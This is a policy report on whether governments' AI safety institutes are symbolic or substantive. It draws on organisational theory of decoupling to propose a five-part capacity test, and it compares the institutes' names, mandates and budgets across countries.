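# Symbolic and Substantive Adoption of AI Safety Institutes across Countries

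## AI safety institutes and the countries that have them

An AI safety institute is a body that a government has set up or designated to study and test advanced AI systems. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, the month of the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Within a year, nine countries and the European Union had formed an international network of such bodies. Other governments, most recently Germany's, have announced institutes outside the network. The bodies differ a good deal in size and legal status, and several have dropped "safety" from their names.

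*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) bases the usual description of an AI safety institute on the British, American and Japanese bodies. These were technical organisations inside government, with a mandate confined to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They did research, worked on standards and linked governments with companies and researchers, and testing AI systems was part of all this work. Not every body fits this description, since the EU's AI Office enforces a law, the AI Act, and Singapore gave the job to an existing government body. The paper still counts such bodies as institutes, because their own governments sometimes described them that way and because they filled the role of an institute at international meetings. A definition based on function also has the advantage of still applying after a government renames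 its institute, which has happened more than once.

### What the institutes test, and how

Most of the testing concerns frontier models. An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Under the Bletchley Declaration, the governments' joint statement from the 2023 summit, frontier models are highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The declaration also includes narrower systems with comparably dangerous abilities. Because this definition depends on the most advanced models of the day, an institute has to start testing again with each generation. In October 2026, the British institute was evaluating a new generation that included Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test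 latest AI models, minister says*.

A model evaluation is one or more tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, especially where its abilities could help someone cause harm. Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* describes several methods. Testers can run the model through a long series of tasks automatically and score the results. They can try to draw out harmful answers or unsafe behaviour, which is known as red-teaming. They can measure "uplift", meaning how much the model adds to a person's ability to do something, including something dangerous. Where the model works as an agent and takes actions by itself, they can test how it behaves when pursuing a goal.

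The British institute does not claim to designate any system as safe, and it keeps some of its methods confidential so that developers cannot prepare a model for the test. Kore and Dhawan report a more basic objection from researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The researchers say that a developer can train a model on the test questions, and that a small change to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably, so a result for one version may not hold for the next. If they are right, a government learns little from running a published test once. It needs people who can devise new tests and renewed access to the model whenever the developer changes it.

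### Why governments wanted their own testers

Governments set up institutes to test AI models, though they could have left this to companies or existing agencies. The Bletchley signatories were concerned because nobody fully understands what frontier models can do, which makes their abilities hard to predict. They worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Araujo and colleagues argue that a health or transport regulator can deal with AI in its own field, but that a dedicated body makes sense for the most advanced models because they change so fast and governments have so much catching up to do. Kore and Dhawan argue that in-house expertise also lets a state check what companies claim about the safety of their own products.

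*The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a September 2024 survey by the think tank CFG, describes the institutes as a way to build state capacity. On this view, a government facing an uncertain technology should first gather information so that it can act quickly once it knows more. An institute can therefore be worth having before there is any law for it to apply.

In June 2026 the German government gave a more immediate reason for founding its institute. Anthropic's Mythos model had just found security holes in various programs, some of them unnoticed for decades. According to dpa-AFX's *Bundesregierung gründet KI-Sicherheitsinstitut*, the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wanted experts who could test such models quickly and advise the government on them. Dependence on foreign suppliers adds to the worry. Britain has no major AI developer of its own, and its AI minister,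 Kanishka Narayan, conceded in October 2026 that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The model had critics from the start. Some of the critics Araujo and colleagues cite thought the institutes would duplicate the work of standards bodies. Others feared that a narrow focus on advanced systems would draw attention away from fairness and bias, or from national competitiveness. The most awkward criticism is that the institutes' closeness to industry, though productive, may compromise their impartiality. It is hard to see how the first institutes could have avoided this closeness, because a body without regulatory powers can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. The British institute's early standing owed much to the promises of access that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, obtained from OpenAI, Google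 DeepMind and Anthropic.

### From two institutes to a network

The UK and the US both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. The British one had begun that April as the Foundation Model Taskforce and became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. Japan followed in February 2024. At the second AI safety summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, governments signed a statement of intent on cooperation between their institutes. CFG lists among the signatories the six jurisdictions whose bodies it studied (the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore and France), as well as Australia, Canada, Germany, Italy and South Korea. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Kore and Dhawan date the Network's launch to the Seoul summit, but the British government, which now coordinates the Network, dates it to November.

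The membership has been stable since then. The UK government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (9 December 2025) lists ten members, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the Network's meeting in Seoul that year, lists the same ten. Kenya is a member although it is not on CFG's list of Seoul signatories. Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but are not members themselves, though they belong to the EU, which is a member. The members exchange methods and run some joint tests, and in 2026 they completed a first guidance document for outside evaluators.

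| Member | Body | Host body, with the year of the information | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Name missing | Missing | UK AISI |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Missing | UK AISI |
| European Union | AI Office | European Commission, Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (2024) | CFG |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | Missing for INESIA; the computer science institute Inria and the metrology laboratory LNE ran an AI Evaluation Center (2024) | UK AISI, CFG |
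| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency (2024) | CFG |
| Kenya | Name missing | Missing | UK AISI |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute, a role that the government gave to its Digital Trust Centre in 2024 | Infocomm Media Development Authority (2024) | UK AISI, CFG |
| South Korea | Name missing | Missing | UK AISI |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2024) | CFG |
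| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department (2026) | NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* |

UK AISI refers to institutes in all ten jurisdictions but names only those whose publications it describes, so the missing names for Australia, Kenya and South Korea do not show that any of them lacks an institute. In September 2024, CFG left Australia and South Korea out of its comparison because neither had announced much detail about its plans, but that information is now two years old and may be out of date.

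Some of the hosts in the table may also be out of date. The British entry is the clearest case, because the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government, announced the institute's new vice-chair in September 2026 (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). For Japan, the sources disagree even about the host in 2024. Araujo and colleagues place the institute under the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation.

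The EU's place on the list is open to dispute. CFG argued that the AI Office "is not an AI Safety Institute". The European Commission designed the office to carry out the AI Act and gave it an institute's duties only when the Network was formed. It was also the only body in the survey with regulatory powers. But the office has an AI safety unit and is responsible for evaluating general-purpose models, so it meets a definition that includes designated bodies, regardless of how well it does the work.

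### Institutes outside the Network

Germany has gone furthest among the governments without a seat of their own. Its National Security Council, a cabinet-level committee under the chancellor, formally decided to establish the institute on 8 June 2026. The institute started work in Berlin at the end of August as AISI Deutschland, with two existing agencies at its core, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*. The Federal Office for Information Security deals with attacks on AI systems and their misuse. The Federal Network Agency, a regulator, deals with unintended failures, such as medical software that misses a tumour. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) describe "virtual beginnings" and an unsettled scope in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*.

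The industry association Bitkom wrote that a German institute "should follow the British model" as closely as possible, and it pressed for salaries above the public pay scale. This was advice to a government that had not yet decided these matters. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI Safety Institute* goes further than Bitkom's own words, reporting that the association called the British institute the explicit model for the German one.

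The evidence for India is thinner. After the Paris summit of February 2025, Kore and Dhawan listed it in a second wave of emerging institutes, along with Canada, Germany, Brazil and Israel. They listed Germany more than a year before its government decided to create an institute, so inclusion can reflect only an intention. In Paris, Brazil announced an institute for environmental applications, which may have little to do with testing frontier models.

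By 2024, China had a similarly named body, the Chinese AI Safety Network, which brought together several research organisations. Araujo and colleagues left it out of their count because they found little government involvement and could not tell whether its participants would have done the same projects without it.

### The changes of name

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, called this "the logical next step" and said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. Bias and freedom of speech fell outside its remit. Kore and Dhawan regard the change as a real narrowing of purpose, and note that the institute also replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public material.

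On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the American AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Days earlier, the Trump administration had still been considering a name that kept the word "Safety", according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), and an early draft of the press release left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reports, but he also promised that the centre would keep commercial AI systems secure. The institute's consortium of companies and universities dropped "Safety" from its name in May 2026.

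The second change came in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* was using the centre's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The wording and dates make a connection likely, though neither report draws one. The centre still has the task of evaluating models for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, through voluntary agreements with developers, so it remains an AI safety institute by function. NIST also gives it the task of defending American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, which is far from what the founders of the first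 institutes described.

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the Network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became Network Coordinator. The new name contains neither "safety" nor "institutes". Canada and Singapore still call their bodies AI Safety Institutes, and Germany, the latest country to found an institute, chose an English name that includes both "Security" and "Safety".

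A count of institutes by name therefore misses the two oldest, and a count of Network members misses Germany. Either count also gives the same weight to the British institute, which receives models before their release, and to a body about which outsiders know little more than its name. Early in 2025, Kore and Dhawan addressed this problem by sorting their catalogue into operating institutes, institutes that still existed only on paper, and countries that take part in the Network without having an institute. But even an operating institute may have very few resources. The French body's contribution to the Network's 2026 publications was a paper on what evaluators should do first when they are short of time, computing power, expertise and access to models. Those resources, together with money and a legal mandate, make up an institute's capacity. The rest of this report examines how much of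 the spread of institutes since November 2023 has been a spread of capacity.

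## What makes an adoption symbolic or substantive

Decades before any government founded an AI safety institute, sociologists were studying organisations that adopt a structure without the work behind it. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) introduced the basic distinction between an organisation's formal structure and what its people do from day to day, which may be quite different. The formal structure is the list of offices, departments and programmes and the goals that connect them. Most theorists of the time held that organisations build formal structures to coordinate complicated work. Meyer and Rowan argued that many organisations build them because society expects them. A firm puts up No Smoking signs, whether or not anyone enforces them, because it would look negligent without them. It employs economists whose analyses may go unread, because the analyses make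 its plans look sound to investors.

An organization's name can inspire confidence even in people who know little about its work. Meyer and Rowan point out that people can say "the engineers will solve this" without knowing who the engineers are or what they will do. The right label can also win an activity support and money. A minister who promises that the national AI safety institute will look into a new model benefits in the same way, since few listeners know how many people work there.

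An organisation that adopts a structure because others expect it often finds that the structure gets in the way of practical work. According to Meyer and Rowan, organisations usually respond by decoupling, which means keeping a lasting gap between their formal structure and what they do. Managers leave the work to professionals and do not look closely, goals become vague, data on results disappear, and inspection becomes a formality. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments go along with this because accepting credentials at face value is easier than checking them. In *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, Boxenbaum writes that expectations lead to decoupling when they conflict with the practical task or with one another. The American centre may face conflicting expectations, because it has to find dangers in AI models and also defend American companies against foreign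 regulation.

Meyer and Rowan also arrange organisations on a scale by how easily anyone can judge their output. Schools, research units and government offices are near the difficult end. An AI safety institute probably belongs there too, because few outsiders can tell a thorough model evaluation from a superficial one. This is a reason to expect decoupling among institutes, but decoupled institutes may still be useful. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall, and they thought the ceremony might bind people to make a real effort.

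### Why governments copy one another

DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that organisations in the same field often become alike because each tries to deal rationally with uncertainty and constraint. They distinguished three pressures towards uniformity. Coercive pressure comes from political influence and the need to appear legitimate, as when a funder makes a certain procedure a condition of its grants. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because people who do not know what works tend to copy others who seem to know. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members carry similar ideas of good practice from one employer to the next.

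Mimetic pressure is the easiest to find in the institutes' history. Araujo and colleagues judge that British preparations for the Bletchley summit heavily influenced the American and Japanese institutes, and the German industry association Bitkom publicly asked its government to follow the British model. The exchange of testing methods within the Network is a plausible source of normative pressure. Coercive pressure looks weak, although the summits may have made governments feel they should have something to announce.

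The kind of pressure that leads a government to adopt an institution doesn't determine whether the adoption is symbolic, though it may affect the odds. A government can copy an institution out of uncertainty and then fund it generously. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) cites a study of the worldwide spread of stock exchanges, in which Weber and colleagues found decoupling more likely where coercion had driven the spread. AI safety institutes have spread largely voluntarily, which is mildly encouraging if the finding carries over to them, but stock exchanges are very different institutions.

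### Policies without practice, and practice without purpose

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two forms of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out. In means–ends decoupling, it carries out the policy faithfully, but the policy has no clear link to the organisation's main purpose. Bromley and Powell argue that researchers had concentrated on the first form, although the second is now more widespread and consequential. They warn that means–ends decoupling makes organisations more complex, keeps them in perpetual reform and often diverts resources from their core goals.

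In their article with Hwang, they call the two outcomes symbolic adoption and symbolic implementation. They interviewed the leaders of 200 charities in the San Francisco Bay Area about strategic planning, which charities had borrowed from business. Ninety-three had a plan or were writing their first. Some of these believed fervently in their plans, while others struggled or failed to put them into practice. They attribute symbolic adoption to a lack of "will or capacity", so the category includes charities that wanted to plan but did not know how, as well as those that never meant to.

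An AI safety institute has a gap between policy and practice if it was founded to test models and tests none. It has a gap between means and ends if it tests diligently but the results make no difference to anyone's safety. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute point to the second gap when they object that a result for one version of a product may not hold for the next. A personal essay on veda.ng (August 2026) also points to it, complaining that companies still release models on their own schedule while the British institute publishes its findings afterwards, or just before by invitation.

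In this report, symbolic adoption refers only to a gap between policy and practice. An institute that runs real tests with its own staff counts as substantive adoption, even if the tests turn out to have protected nobody. This standard is narrow, but outsiders can often find out whether a test took place, while the test's effect on safety may be disputed for years.

### Isomorphic mimicry

Researchers on economic development have applied the same ideas to whole states. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) describes "isomorphic mimicry", in which organisations keep their legitimacy by imitating the forms of modern institutions without performing their functions. One of its examples is a courthouse that an international assistance mission built in the Solomon Islands for millions of dollars. The courts used it twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept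 growing.

In their explanation, an organisation can justify itself by pointing to what it has accomplished or to the success of its design elsewhere. Where funders and superiors accept the second justification, imitation is a sensible strategy, and staff who merely follow the rules do as well as staff who solve problems. A government would be using the second justification if it defended its AI safety institute by citing the British one or its seat in the Network.

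State capacity, which Pritchett and colleagues call state capability for implementation, is the ability of a state's organisations to carry out what the government has decided. They distinguish it from the quality of the policy itself, and they distinguish officials' resources from how officials use them, because trained and equipped staff can still spend their time on mere compliance or do nothing. Their clearest case is Indian primary schools, where a 1996 survey of rural schools found 48 per cent of teachers absent. From 2001 the national government paid for more teachers, training and buildings. When researchers returned in 2008, enrolment had risen and many buildings were better, but the preliminary figure for absence was again 48 per cent. An equivalent AI safety institute would have a budget, engineers and a computing cluster but never evaluate a model.

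The analogy with AI safety institutes has limits. Pritchett and colleagues wrote about poor countries whose reforms depended partly on foreign donors, and most members of the Network are rich. They accept that copying is the right approach where a problem has a universal technical solution, such as a cheap vaccine. They object to copying in services such as schooling and justice, which need huge numbers of individual judgements by people on the spot. Model evaluation seems to fall between the two. A set of test questions runs the same way in Nairobi as in London, so borrowing it makes sense. But a country's ability to compete with private salaries for evaluators, and to persuade a developer to hand over an unreleased model, depends heavily on its circumstances.

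### A test with five dimensions

Adoption is substantive when an AI safety institute has the means to do the work its name implies and does that work, and symbolic when it has only the name. Applying these definitions requires knowing what the means are and what would count as evidence for them. Of the five dimensions below, four are means and the fifth, testing, is the work itself.

| Dimension | Evidence that a body has it | Weak evidence by itself |
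|---|---|---|
| Money | Funds released to the body for a stated year | A pledge at a summit, or a national AI budget that also pays for other things |
| Technical staff | Employees who can design and run model evaluations | Authorised posts that nobody has filled |
| Computing power | Hardware or cloud services that the body can use for its own tests | A national supercomputer on which the body has no allocation |
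| Mandate | A law, order or ministerial decision that gives the body the task of testing advanced AI | Membership of the Network |
| Testing | An evaluation of an advanced model that the body itself carried out, with a date | A published framework, or another body's results |

To meet the threshold for each of the four means, an institute needs enough of it to test one current frontier model without another body making up a shortfall. The threshold rises as models advance, so an institute that met it in 2024 may no longer do so. An institute that falls short on any one of the four lacks the means to test by itself, since even a generous budget achieves little if there is nobody to hire. Access to unreleased models is also part of capacity, but it belongs under testing because a promise of access proves little until someone uses it.

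To meet the mandate criterion in the table, an institute needs an instruction to test but does not need power over companies. None of the first institutes would meet the criterion if it required that power. The power to compel companies makes a mandate stronger and is worth recording separately.

Each entry should be yes, no or missing, with a date. The difference between "no" and "missing" matters because governments publish little about some of these bodies. The veda.ng essay gives the example of South Korea, whose 2026 budget includes a very large sum for AI in general that a careless reader could mistake for safety spending. The essay reports finding no separate figure for the institute that could be checked, so the right entry is "missing".

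Recording form and function separately also has a precedent. Pritchett and colleagues report that when assessors graded Mozambique's public finances on a standard international scale, the indicators for laws and formal changes averaged a B and those for implementation averaged a C. A single grade would have hidden the difference. The five entries are likewise more informative side by side than as one verdict, and combining them into a score requires deciding how to weight them.

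Setting the label against the means gives four positions.

| | Has the means to test | Lacks the means to test |
|---|---|---|
| Has the label | Substantive adoption if the body also tests, as the British institute does; idle capacity if it does not | Symbolic adoption if the body does not test; borrowed capacity if it tests with another body's tools, staff or access |
| Lacks the label | Capacity without the label, e.g. a security agency that tests AI models under its own name | No adoption |

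Counting institutes by name or by Network membership leaves out governments in the lower left cell, which may be quite capable of testing models but have never called the responsible office an institute. Pritchett and colleagues use Dutch schools to show that different institutional forms can do the same job. The Netherlands pays for pupils to attend a school of their choice and has no large ministry running the schools, yet its pupils perform at or slightly above the average for rich countries. Institutions with the same form can also differ widely in how well they work.

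### Hard cases

The EU AI Office belongs in the upper row even though it never took the name "AI safety institute", because the EU belongs to the Network and membership is enough for the label. Its mandate is stronger than that of any of the first institutes. According to the veda.ng essay, since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand technical documents from developers, restrict the release of a model and impose fines. But like any other body, the office still needs a yes under testing, and having the power to evaluate models is not enough for one. CFG objects that the Commission designed the office for a different purpose, but this does not affect the result, because the five dimensions concern what a body has and does.

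Under the definition, a Network member without a working institute has adopted symbolically if it has no staff who could test a model and nobody there tests one. These facts are hard to establish. The veda.ng essay says of Kenya and Australia that "signing is not hiring," but it offers no evidence about either country beyond the signature. Until someone produces a staff list or confirms that there are no staff, several entries for such countries are missing and their adoption can't be classified.

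A government institute that only writes standards is not a substantive adoption, even if it has a proper budget and capable engineers. The first institutes worked on standards too, but testing was part of everything they did. The standards-only institute is not symbolic either, because it may have ample resources, and it is not decoupled, because it does exactly what its founders set it up to do. The definition leaves it in between, so whether to count it depends on the purpose of the count. A count of governments that could examine a dangerous new model next month should leave it out.

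A body that tests but does not publish is harder to classify because outsiders have little evidence of its work. Secrecy can have good reasons, as with the methods that the British institute keeps from developers. Yet Meyer and Rowan list missing performance data among the typical signs of decoupling, so a lack of publications is consistent with either a discreet institute or an idle one. Outsiders have to look for confirmation elsewhere, such as in a developer's statement that the institute examined its model or in an auditor's report. Where there is none, the entry for testing is missing, even though the body may be a substantive adoption.

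The last case is an institute that has done little only because it is new. Germany's institute opened only weeks before October 2026, so it would be unfair to expect it to have tested much by then. Decoupling is a lasting gap, so a new institute cannot yet have one. Pritchett and colleagues warn against "premature load bearing", in which reformers damage a new organisation by asking it to perform tasks that are too complex, too early. But an institute can also use its newness as a permanent excuse. Meyer and Rowan observe that an organisation can deal with its failings by promising reform, so that the real organisation always lies in the future.

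The definition does not set how long a gap must last, so any limit is a convention. Two years is reasonable because it gives a government time to pass at least one annual budget after the announcement and hire people with the money. The period should start at the announcement, when the government takes the label, because otherwise an institute that never opened would never be judged. Under this rule, Germany's institute would be judged in June 2028 and India's, which was announced on 30 January 2025 according to the veda.ng essay, at the end of January 2027.

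### Is "symbolic" an accusation?

Staff at a small institute may hear "symbolic" as an accusation of bad faith, as though the government had wanted the appearance of safety without the expense. The literature partly encourages this reading. Pritchett and colleagues describe organisational forms as camouflage for a persistent lack of function, and camouflage is usually deliberate.

The evidence on motives is more mixed. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) used 359 interviews to study 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where a firm's responses arose locally, without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes emerged without a plan. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence that ceremony produces "is in no way fraudulent".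 An official can announce an institute in the sincere belief that it will soon have evaluators, and it may still have none three years later.

Outsiders can observe the gap between what an organization adopts and what it does. In *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, Westphal and Zajac studied large American corporations that adopted plans to buy back their own shares in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when outside pressure favoured such plans. Some corporations carried out the purchases, while others adopted a plan without making the corresponding investment. A researcher can make this comparison without settling whether the directors meant to mislead anyone, and can compare an institute's announced tasks with its record of tests in the same way. "Symbolic" then describes how a body's label relates to its means and practice at a given date.

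Motives still matter for predicting what will happen next. A government that wants to test models but cannot find evaluators may be able to do so once it offers better salaries, whereas one that wanted only a seat at international meetings has little reason to try. Telling the two apart requires a different kind of evidence, such as budget requests that a finance ministry refused or job advertisements that drew no suitable candidates.

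## Budgets: money promised, granted and spent

People use the word "budget" for four different kinds of sum, and comparisons between AI safety institutes often mix them.

A multi-year pledge is the total a government says it will provide over several years. For example, Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$50 million for its institute from 2024 to 2029, as CFG reports. A pledge shows what a government intends, but ministers can revise it, and the total does not show how much the institute will receive in any one year.

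A yearly grant is money that a government or parliament releases to a body for one financial year. The American centre depends on such grants because Congress decides its funding annually.

Actual spending is what the body has paid out by the end of the year. In British accounts it is called the outturn. It can differ a good deal from the grant, because departments move money between purposes and between years. For example, the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) cut its capital budget for industrial strategy from £602.3 million to £415.9 million within one year and moved £180 million for EU programmes into later years, according to its *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*. None of this money was for UK AISI, but DSIT hosted the institute and could have adjusted its funds in the same way.

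The last kind of figure is a programme total, of which the institute receives some share. For India, according to veda.ng, the only sum in the parliamentary record that corresponds to the institute is ₹20.46 crore (204.6 million rupees) for the "Safe & Trusted AI" part of a much larger national programme. The institute might receive all of this or very little.

Of the four kinds of budget figure, only yearly grants and records of spending are good evidence of funding when testing for substantive adoption. A pledge counts once the government starts paying, and a programme total counts once someone identifies the institute's share.

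### The British figures

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has the most complete budget record of any institute. Its website lists funding of £66 million per financial year, without saying which year. DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) gives the institute £240 million within the department's research budget for the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30. That averages £60 million a year, slightly less than the website's figure, but both could be right if the £66 million is for an earlier year. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the £240 million was part of the £2 billion that the government promised for its AI Opportunities Action Plan.

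In October 2026, a few days before the annual Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised an additional £120 million for the institute. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists the same sum among the Budget measures. Neither source gives the period the money covers, although the Treasury announcement does give one for the AI Economics Institute, which will get an extra £23 million over three years.

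The Treasury has not said what period the additional £120 million covers, so the yearly increase is unknown. If the money covers the three financial years from 2027–28 to 2029–30, it adds £40 million a year and brings the institute's annual budget to about £100 million. If the institute receives it all in one year, its budget for that year triples from £60 million to £180 million.

Actual spending is harder to establish. DSIT's accounts give a total outturn of £15,506 million for the department and its public bodies in 2025–26, but their overview of spending only breaks this down into broad budget lines. The Supplementary Estimate puts AI in the same line as broadband, telecoms and two regulators. The core department spent £198 million under that line, which probably includes UK AISI's spending, but the overview doesn't list the institute separately. Computer Weekly reported in 2026 that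 the institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Its costs should then appear in a different set of accounts, which may make them harder to trace.

### Figures for the other bodies

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 2026 carried by ABC News, puts the allocation for CAISSI, the US center, at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The ratio fits a British budget of £60 million, or about $80 million. The veda.ng essay cites a higher estimate for the 2026 fiscal year, about $15 million, from a body it calls IFP. This estimate includes money from a two-year loan from a government technology fund as well as an appropriation of up to $10 million, so the two figures are compatible.

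The administration asked Congress for $27 million for the 2027 fiscal year, according to veda.ng. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion for the whole bill, and its introduction supports NIST's work on AI in general terms. Neither shows how much the centre will receive, so $10 million is still the best figure.

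The EU AI Office started with €46.5 million, which the Commission reallocated from existing budgets and which also had to cover the office's work as a regulator. CFG found no information on the scale of later funding. To compare the EU's funding with other countries', the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, assumed in *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (September 2024) that the money covered five years, or €9.3 million a year. The veda.ng essay puts the office's staff at more than 125 in August 2026, which would leave at most about €74,000 per person before any spending on computing. This seems too little, and the true yearly figure is probably higher, but nobody has published it.

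For Singapore, veda.ng repeats a figure of S$10 million a year from other write-ups. This is in addition to a S$50 million grant in 2022 to the Digital Trust Centre, which later became the institute. CFG could not establish how much of the grant remained.

Australia's institute is the newest in the Network with a published budget. Dudley-Nicholson reported from a Senate hearing in early 2026 that it has A$29.9 million over four years, including A$3.5 million in the 2025–26 financial year (*AI on a budget*).

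No usable budget figure exists for four other members, Japan, South Korea, Kenya and France. In 2024 CFG described the funding of the Japanese and French bodies as unclear, and the Center for AI Policy noted that neither country had announced a budget. An essay on veda.ng reports that the Japanese government has since said it will double the size and budget of its institute, but that the doubled sum could not be found in any official budget line. The essay gives no figure for the other three bodies, although the French one has published work and so must have some funding.

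### Converting the figures

Dividing a pledge by the number of years it covers and converting the result into US dollars makes it comparable with a yearly grant. Australia's A$29.9 million over four years is A$7.475 million a year, or about US$5.2 million at a rounded rate of 70 US cents to the Australian dollar. A rate five cents higher or lower changes the result by less than US$0.4 million.

The four-year average overstates the institute's budget for 2025–26, which was only A$3.5 million (about US$2.5 million). The other A$26.4 million is for the following three years, or A$8.8 million (about US$6.2 million) a year. The 2025–26 figure is the best guide to what the institute could do in its first months. The four-year average is suitable for comparing it with Canada's institute, for which CFG reports only a total.

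The table below converts pounds and Singapore dollars at rates taken from news reports of October 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives £120 million as $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives the same sum as S$205.2 million, which makes a Singapore dollar worth about 78 US cents. The Australian rate is the rounded one above, and the Canadian rate is also rounded, at 72 US cents. The table covers India and the members of the Network but leaves out Germany, whose institute had been open for only a few months.

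| Body | Latest figure | Date of the information | Type | Yearly equivalent (US$) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £240 million for 2026–27 to 2029–30 | July 2026 | Multi-year pledge | 80 million | DSIT |
| United Kingdom, addition | £120 million | October 2026 | Pledge without a stated period | Missing | HM Treasury |
| United States | $10 million a year | November 2026 | Yearly grant | 10 million | ABC News |
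| European Union | €46.5 million | 2024 | Set-up money without a stated period | Missing | CFG |
| Singapore | About S$10 million a year | August 2026 | Yearly sum, not confirmed in official papers | 7.8 million | veda.ng |
| Canada | C$50 million for 2024–2029 | 2024 | Multi-year pledge | 7.2 million | CFG |
| Australia | A$29.9 million over four years | Early 2026 | Multi-year pledge, with a known grant for 2025–26 | 5.2 million on average; 2.5 million in 2025–26 | Dudley-Nicholson |
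| India | ₹20.46 crore | August 2026 | Programme total; the institute's share is missing | Missing | veda.ng |
| Japan | Missing | August 2026 | Missing | Missing | veda.ng |
| South Korea | Missing | August 2026 | Missing | Missing | veda.ng |
| France | Missing | 2024 | Missing | Missing | CFG |
| Kenya | Missing | August 2026 | Missing | Missing | veda.ng |

Even without the October addition, the British institute's yearly budget is about eight times that of the next body with a known yearly figure. The other four have budgets of between $5 million and $10 million a year, so close that a shift in exchange rates or a revised budget could change their order. The table has no figures for actual spending. More than two years after the C$50 million pledge to Canada's institute, veda.ng found no clear public record of how much the institute had spent.

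### Two common errors

People often mistake a country's national AI budget for its safety institute's budget. South Korea's national AI budget for 2026 is 10.1 trillion won, which veda.ng describes as industrial policy. India's national AI programme has ₹10,372 crore, about 500 times the amount for its safety component.

techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary of the British Budget of 2026 by the technology industry's trade association, lists more than £415 million for "AI security initiatives". The AI Security Institute gets £120 million of this, though the similar wording makes it easy to mistake the whole sum for the institute's budget. The rest goes to a biosecurity programme, a cyber-defence scheme and a centre for finding software vulnerabilities. The Budget's whole AI package comes to more than £700 million.

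The Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026) describes a plan worth A$225.2 million over four years to increase the use of AI in the Australian public service. The department's own part is A$28.9 million, close to the A$29.9 million for Australia's safety institute, also over four years, but its purpose is to speed up AI adoption. The simplest way to avoid confusing the two sums is to look for a sentence in which the government names the institute next to the sum.

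The other mistake is to compare a multi-year total with a yearly sum. The Center for AI Policy did this when it ranked the United States last among governments that had announced funding, behind the UK, the EU, Canada and Singapore. It set one year's American grant against totals for several years elsewhere. Canada's C$50 million, about US$36 million, was more than three times the American $10 million, but it comes to US$7.2 million a year. The Center acknowledged that American funding would be "middling at best" once annualised. Its point that the US spends little on safety for a country with so much AI investment does not depend on the ranking.

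hey.paris, a blog on Australian AI policy, calls Australia's A$29.9 million "a fraction" of Britain's £100 million. It is right about the direction, but the comparison mixes currencies as well as periods. In US dollars the two totals are about $21 million and $134 million, which suggests that Britain outspends Australia about six to one. Using the yearly equivalents in the table, the ratio is about fifteen to one.

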